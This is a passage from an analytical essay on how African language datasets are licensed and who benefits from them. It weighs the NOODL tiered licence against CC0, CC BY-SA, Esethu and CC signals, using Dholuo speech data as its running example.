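Each storyteller would get 10,000 shillings and each student 50,000. Achieng might ask why a student who transcribed her tale should earn five times as much as she does, and it is better to have that argument before the money arrives. Okorie admits that people often disagree about percentages and suggests that each dataset community develop its own custom. It is not entirely clear when contributors should set the percentages. In Okorie's account of the music business, contributors fill them in when the song is finished, whereas CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* has dataset contributors agree on them at the outset. Agreeing early prevents some quarrels, but at that stage nobody knows who will do most of the work.

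The sheet has less legal effect than the table might suggest. Okorie says that split sheets are neither copyright agreements nor licences. To give Achieng part of its copyright, the university would need a signed assignment registered with the Copyright Board under Kenyan law. If the university released the tales under CC BY, the company could use them for free, leaving no fee to divide.

Individual shares also become tiny in a large project. If the 1,195 speakers in the real Dholuo collection divided the same 400,000 shillings equally, each would get about 335 shillings, minus the cost of paying them. A common fund or a shared tool makes more sense at that scale, which is roughly what Omino says communities have told her. However, the invented sheet includes the fund only because somebody thought to add it, since a list of contributors would normally leave out the millions of Luo who recorded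 nothing.

### Who can speak for a language?

Most of Omino's proposals require someone who can agree or refuse on a community's behalf. A public meeting might be enough for a few thousand speakers in neighbouring villages, but Swahili has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no common body has the authority to license it for them. Dholuo is spoken in Tanzania as well as Kenya, and Maasai and Somali, which African Next Voices also records in Kenya, are spoken across borders too.

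The 2016 Act offers a partial answer. Where several communities share a cultural expression, county governments register each of them as an owner, and where the expression crosses the border, the government registers the Kenyan owners. When nobody can identify an owner, a county or the national government holds the rights on the people's behalf. This could work for a particular dance, but it is harder to apply to a language, because a foreign company that failed to get permission in Kisumu could record Dholuo speakers in Tanzania instead. The Kenyan owners would then have little bargaining power from threatening to refuse.

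A project could instead consult only the people it records. This is practical, and CIPIT sometimes uses the word "community" in a similarly narrow way. CIPIT's *NOODL*, for example, applies it to a Maseno University research centre working with Dholuo data collectors. In Omino's terms, such a group is mainly a data community. Her argument for benefits rests on the generations who preserved the language, and people who sign up for a recording project have no better claim to represent those generations than other speakers do.

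Speakers will also disagree with one another, and Okorie and Marivate acknowledge that the communities involved in African language data often have conflicting interests. The 2016 Act leaves the parties to settle ownership disputes under customary law or by another method they agree on, and it requires owners to consult members through traditional processes. Those processes may give elders more influence than young women. If a young woman wants a health helpline in her language and the elders distrust the company behind it, Omino's model does not settle who should prevail. Omino's veto is easier to defend where she limits it to harmful applications, and easiest for uses such as surveillance, which affect people who never agreed to take part. For ordinary uses, it seems better to let individuals decide about their own voices.

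Consultations, repeated permissions and audits cost about the same for a rich project as for a poor one, so they would burden a volunteer group more than a large company. They would also demand more of contributors. Elikplim Sabblah told the IGF panel that some people in Ghana were already tired of contributing to data collection schemes. He recommended more outreach, but repeatedly asking them for permission may tire them further.

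NaijaVoices is a collection of more than 1,800 hours of speech in Nigerian languages. According to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, its maker, Lanafrica, lets researchers use the data for free and requires commercial users to sign agreements that send support back to the language communities. Lanafrica therefore has to negotiate mainly when someone expects to make money. The article gives no figures for what communities have received, so it doesn't show how much they have benefited. The arrangement would also do little to prevent harmful non-commercial uses, such as state surveillance.

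Govender's warning about extraction within Africa is also relevant here. Omino's principle that anyone who profits from a community's data must give something back would apply equally to start-ups in Nairobi and California. The principle offers less protection against intermediaries, such as a university, a county government or a self-appointed leader, who could negotiate in the community's name and keep most of the benefit. The audits Omino proposes would reveal this only if ordinary speakers could see the accounts.

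Open access, which Sabblah favours, would avoid many of these difficulties because nobody would need to identify a representative or negotiate a fee. The 2016 Act is closer in principle to Omino's position, since it lets members of a community use their expressions in customary ways and restricts uses outside that setting. Omino's practical objection to open access is that if everyone can use the data for free, larger foreign firms will beat local companies to the market, and local companies will stop investing in language data. That is plausible, but neither she nor Sabblah offered evidence of how open datasets had affected African firms. The two may also agree more than their principles suggest. Sabblah told the same panel that alternative licences such as NOODL were worth considering, and Wanzare argued that a project could share its data openly and still share the benefits.

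## Licensing the dataset: how the NOODL licence works and where it can fail

The NOODL licence is Omino's practical alternative to open access. Okorie led the project that produced it in 2024, with Omino as co-investigator. Its full name begins with Nwulite Obodo, an Igbo phrase that Omino translates as developing, raising or building the community. *It's the NOODL License* (Okorie, 2025) traces the idea to discussions with African NLP researchers, funders and legal scholars. Under the licence, people in poorer countries may use a dataset for free, while people in richer countries must give something in return.

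Okorie and Omino make the full case for it in their 2025 article. Okorie conceived the article and wrote the manuscript, and Omino helped refine it. Both take responsibility for the argument, but the wording is better evidence of Okorie's thinking than of Omino's.

### The case against identical terms

Okorie and Omino accept that standard open licences make sharing simple, but object that giving everyone the same terms favours those who already have computing power, money and staff. A large company can build a product from an open dataset while the people who made the dataset are still applying for grants.

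Their main illustration is the story of the fund that imposes CC0. A woman who makes videos in Setswana, a linguist, a translator and a data scientist help to build an annotated collection of text in 20 African languages. Soon after its release, a global technology company uses it to make a translation tool that local schools, start-ups and contributors can't afford. The story draws on conversations held between 2019 and 2024, but it isn't a measured case and doesn't show how often this happens.

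It is also unclear from the story what the contributors have lost. They can still use the dataset for free, and without the company they might have had no tool. They are worse off if the company's product drives out a cheaper local one, and somebody could test whether that happens. Otherwise the complaint depends on Omino's moral claim that a community deserves a return whenever others profit from its language.

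In a second story, two Kenyans with a dataset of crop images look for a suitable licence and find none. A non-commercial licence would keep out the large company but also local start-ups, and an attribution licence would admit both. This is a better argument for NOODL, because the standard licences let an owner restrict how the data is used but not who uses it. An owner could offer everyone a non-commercial licence and make separate deals with businesses, much as NaijaVoices does. But then every start-up in Kisumu would have to negotiate, and a single public licence with two sets of terms avoids that.

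Okorie and Omino find legal support in *Blind SA v Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition* (2022), a judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The case concerned the requirement to get the copyright owner's permission before making a book accessible to blind readers. The court held that the law could not treat everyone who needs books as "similarly situated", and that fairness sometimes requires treating some people more favourably. Okorie and Omino apply the same reasoning to people who need datasets.

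The analogy with *Blind SA* helps answer the charge that a tiered licence discriminates, which the host put to Omino at her 2025 talk. She replied that the licence tries to make the playing field fair. The judgment supports her to the extent that different treatment can be fair, but it doesn't show that identical terms are unjust. In *Blind SA* the law created the barrier, so the court could help blind readers by removing it. CC0 creates no such barrier for a developer in Nairobi, who instead lacks computing power and money. NOODL supplies these only if a foreign user provides them as a benefit. The court was also applying constitutional duties to legislation, whereas the owner of a dataset is choosing terms for its own property and hardly needs a constitutional argument.

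### What the licence requires

CIPIT summarises the licence clause by clause, and Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, analyses it for Open Future, a European think tank. Between them they give these terms:

- The favourable terms are for citizens and residents of developing countries, meaning all countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income.
- These users may use, modify and share the dataset within developing countries without paying royalties.
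- Anyone who shares it must keep the creators' names and the copyright notices.
- Anyone in a developing country who shares an adapted version must use NOODL or a compatible licence.
- Before sending the data outside the developing world, a user must verify where the recipient is.
- Users elsewhere must pay, or provide another benefit that the dataset's provider has specified, before they use the data.
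- A breach ends the permission automatically, but a user who repairs it within 30 days gets the permission back.
- If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to comply with the stricter terms.

The first term is harder to apply than it looks. CIPIT's summary defines the favoured recipient as both a citizen and a resident of a developing country. A Kenyan student in Boston would fail that test, and so would a Korean engineer who lives in Nairobi. Okorie and Omino write more broadly of users "in or from" such countries. Neither version makes clear whether the Nairobi subsidiary of an American company would qualify, which is the case most likely to involve large sums of money.

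### One corpus and three users

Suppose a university in Kisumu releases 100 hours of Dholuo speech and asks users in high-income countries to fund ten scholarships. A Kisumu start-up wants to build a telephone helpline for farmers, a Brazilian university wants to study Dholuo's tones, and a large US company wants its voice assistant to understand the language.

| User | CC0 | CC BY-SA | NOODL |
|---|---|---|---|
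| Kisumu start-up | Free, no conditions | Free, with credit and share-alike | Free, with credit and share-alike; accounts conflict on sales in Kenya |
| Brazilian university | Free, no conditions | Free, with credit and share-alike | Free, with credit and share-alike; location check before sharing with richer countries |
| US company | Free, no conditions | Free, with credit and share-alike | Must fund the scholarships first |

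CC BY-SA would place very few obligations on the US company. It is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adapted version of its data, and a company that keeps both the model and the data private may never have to share anything.

The Brazilian researchers would notice NOODL mainly when they published. If they added tone markings and wanted to share the result with a German laboratory, they would have to check where the laboratory was based, and the laboratory would have to provide a benefit before receiving the data. Posting the file on an ordinary public download page, as many researchers do, would be hard to reconcile with these conditions.

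The US company could also get Dholuo speech data elsewhere. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours under CC0, although volunteers had validated only 30. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* lists Dholuo in another openly licensed speech collection. The Kisumu university could probably get its scholarships only if its recordings had something the free ones lacked, such as farming vocabulary or natural conversation. A tiered licence on one dataset therefore gives the university little bargaining power while other collectors give away similar data, and it would have even less if a funder required CC0 on the next Dholuo project.

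### Can the start-up sell in Kisumu?

In her February 2025 talk, Omino said that African developers would get the data on CC0 terms, other developing countries under a Creative Commons licence, and large technology companies by negotiation. In an article published later that year, Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside Africa and the developing world, so they cannot sell the resulting products to their own communities.

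The licence's text seems to support neither account. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in it. CIPIT's summary repeats the ban on local sales, but cites an explanatory leaflet for it, while citing the licence itself for the surrounding terms. On this evidence the start-up may sell its helpline in Kisumu. It does not get CC0 terms, because it must give credit and share adapted datasets under the same licence. The text also has two tiers, not three, and they depend on the user's country rather than size, so a two-person laboratory in Portugal owes a benefit while a Chinese technology giant does not.

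The ban would be a serious mistake if a court or a cautious investor took it to be part of the licence. Nearly all the customers for a Dholuo helpline live in Kenya and Tanzania, so the start-up could use the dataset for free but would have almost nobody to sell to. It is also unclear whether the ban would apply to a US company that had provided its benefit. If it did not, only the US company, of the two, could sell in Kisumu. The ban is probably meant to stop a community from paying for a product it helped build, as in the Setswana story, but a cap on local prices would do this better. Okorie and Omino wrote both the licence and the article, so they could remove the doubt by publishing a short clarification.

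### Use so far

According to CIPIT's *About NOODL*, the licence was launched on 6 September 2024 at a workshop in Dakar, and in 2025 a centre at Maseno University in Kenya became the first community to use it. The result was DhoNam, a collection of recordings of people reading Dholuo sentences aloud. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) lists 51 hours of recordings from 59 speakers and a release date of 20 December 2025. Participants attended workshops on licensing and then chose NOODL themselves, which is close to the order Omino recommends.

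At least two datasets had been released under NOODL by April 2026, although Tarkowski, writing that month, calls DhoNam the only one. For the other, *Mafoko*, Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) gathered 25,189 entries from South African word lists that government departments and universities had mostly published as PDFs, and released nearly all of them under the licence. They also showed that GPT-4o-mini translated better into Tshivenda when given the right terms. On 20 mathematics sentences, its score on a common measure of overlap with a reference translation rose from 7.33 to 13.33.

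Both datasets come from groups with ties to the licence. CIPIT advised the Maseno group, and Vukosi Marivate's research group at the University of Pretoria helped to develop NOODL. Wider adoption is less certain. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a large South African speech dataset, praises NOODL and criticises standard licences, but the dataset's creators chose CC BY because they wanted openness. Neither CIPIT nor Tarkowski reports any user in a high-income country who has paid or provided a benefit.

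The page for DhoNam might make such a payment harder to demand. It says that users from developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers, such as by funding scholarships or building translation tools, whereas the licence makes a benefit compulsory. A company could reasonably argue that the provider had not specified anything the company had to do. The page also forbids users to reshare the dataset, although the licence allows it. A provider who wants to enforce NOODL's terms would do better to state one definite benefit and add no rules that contradict the licence.

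### Tracing, location and compatibility

Even with clear terms, the university in Kisumu would struggle to detect a breach. A hundred hours of Dholuo would be a tiny part of a large speech model's training data, and the company doesn't have to disclose what it used. Okorie and Omino concede that the owner of a public dataset may be unable to trace violators, let alone sue them. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. A duty to disclose training data would help, but a licence cannot impose that duty on companies that ignore the licence.

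A controlled download page solves part of the problem. The Mozilla Foundation, whose Data Collective hosts DhoNam, lists identity checks, watermarks and tags for individual users among its safeguards. These may show who took or leaked a copy, but not always which model was trained on it. Mafoko has less protection because anyone can download it from public sites such as GitHub.

The 30-day repair period could also weaken the deterrent. If late payment counts as a repair, a company can train first and pay only when somebody catches it, unless the university can also claim damages for the earlier use.

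Location is easier to check than training, but it is a poor measure of a company's power. Tarkowski objects that China falls in the favoured group even though it has some of the largest AI companies. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, the grace period would let those companies keep the favoured terms for another five years. Omino answered doubts about using geography with "why can't you?", which is fair as a point of law but doesn't address where to draw the line. The article is more flexible. It describes geography as only one option and suggests that some kinds of data may need different divisions. A threshold based on a company's worldwide revenue, including its parent's, would fit the argument about unequal resources much better and treat the Portuguese laboratory more fairly.

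Each new licence also makes datasets harder to combine. Mafoko includes a glossary of 100 robotics terms under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, which Marivate and colleagues had to release separately because that licence was incompatible with NOODL. The same problem would probably arise with MakerereNLP, because the share-alike rules of CC BY-SA and NOODL conflict. Okorie and Omino admit that another licence may confuse people and call for guidance and compatibility tools. Tarkowski quotes Okorie's observation, from a workshop exercise, that many people in NLP used open licences without fully understanding them, which supports the call for guidance.

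### Is it open, and who gets the benefit?

Some advocates of openness told NOODL's drafters that it would enclose a common resource. Omino replied, in a remark Tarkowski quotes, that communities do want to share, but "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Okorie and Omino argue that a licence can still be open if it permits some access and use. This definition is too loose, because a subscription database would also meet it. It is more accurate to call NOODL open for most of the world's population and conditional for the rest. The label matters because a funder that insists on an open licence may not accept one that makes some users pay.

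Creative Commons has moved towards Omino's view. Its post *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) concedes that CC licences cannot prevent extractive reuse and describes NOODL as an open licence made for a particular purpose. The concession is significant but not independent, since Omino sits on the Creative Commons board and the post thanks her, Okorie and Marivate for convening the discussions behind it.

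A harder problem for her position is that NOODL does not require the benefit to reach the language community. Foreign users owe it to the dataset's provider, which CIPIT defines as the person or body that grants the rights, and in the Kisumu example that is the university. Omino said that the licence ensures a benefit for the community, but Tarkowski notes that the community decision-making its creators envisage is not in the text. A university could spend the whole payment on its own laboratory without breaching NOODL. The data community would then have a stronger bargaining position, but the language community would still depend on its goodwill. A separate written agreement between the university and the speakers could fix this, but NOODL does not require one.

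### When a user needs no permission

A licence can impose conditions only where the user needs permission. If a copyright exception already allows a company to copy recordings for training, the company can rely on it and ignore NOODL's benefit clause. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens usually applies, rather than Kenyan law. A company that trained in Japan could use an exception open to businesses, and one that trained in the United States could argue fair use.

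CIPIT's own 2023 white paper recommended a Kenyan mining exception like those of Japan and Singapore. Such an exception would have helped Masakhane with JW300, but a broad version would also let companies train on Kenyan datasets in Kenya without paying. Okorie's argument that public-sector research needs no copyright licence raises a similar problem. Maseno is a public university, so an American research group might use the same reasoning to train on DhoNam for free.

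Okorie and Omino do not address this conflict in their article, but they point toward an answer when they write that an owner's power to license can also come from contracts, confidentiality and technical locks. The Kisumu university could keep its files behind a login and require each user to accept a contract before downloading. The contract might bind even a user who needed no copyright permission. But this is contract override, which can also stop African researchers from mining websites and which the EU's research rule disallows. The contract also would not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

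A narrower exception would reconcile the two aims better. Kenya could let anyone mine data for non-commercial research, even where a contract forbids it, and leave commercial training to licences. Masakhane could then have trained its research models on JW300, while a company training a commercial Dholuo assistant in Kenya would still need permission. The drawback is that local start-ups would need licences too. Whether NOODL could restrict training abroad would still depend on foreign law.

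### Other ways to set conditions

Lelapa AI, a South African research laboratory, thought that NOODL drew its line in the wrong place and wrote the Esethu licence for a dataset in isiXhosa. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) credits NOODL as an inspiration but reserves commercial access for African organisations. Chinese companies therefore get no special treatment, and the Kisumu start-up could clearly sell at home. Proceeds must go into creating more data for the same language through a local partner, whereas NOODL lets the provider decide how to use them. But excluding foreign companies willing to pay gives up what may be the largest source of money, and the licence does not stop an African company from charging its own community too much.

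Creative Commons began with a softer approach called CC signals. In the original design, a creator could attach up to two requests to a file (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The options were credit, a contribution to the creator, a contribution to the wider ecosystem, and use only in open AI models. Like NOODL's benefits, the contributions could take forms other than money, but the requests did not vary with the user's country.

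They were also easy to ignore. Creative Commons announced in *Update on CC Signals* (2026) that the project would no longer be limited to signalling preferences, and said in *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) that attribution must become a requirement. It plans to release an alpha version of its first legal tool in early 2027, according to its *CC Signals* page. Compulsory attribution would help the university in Kisumu get credit for its recordings, but only a compulsory contribution would help it fund the scholarships.
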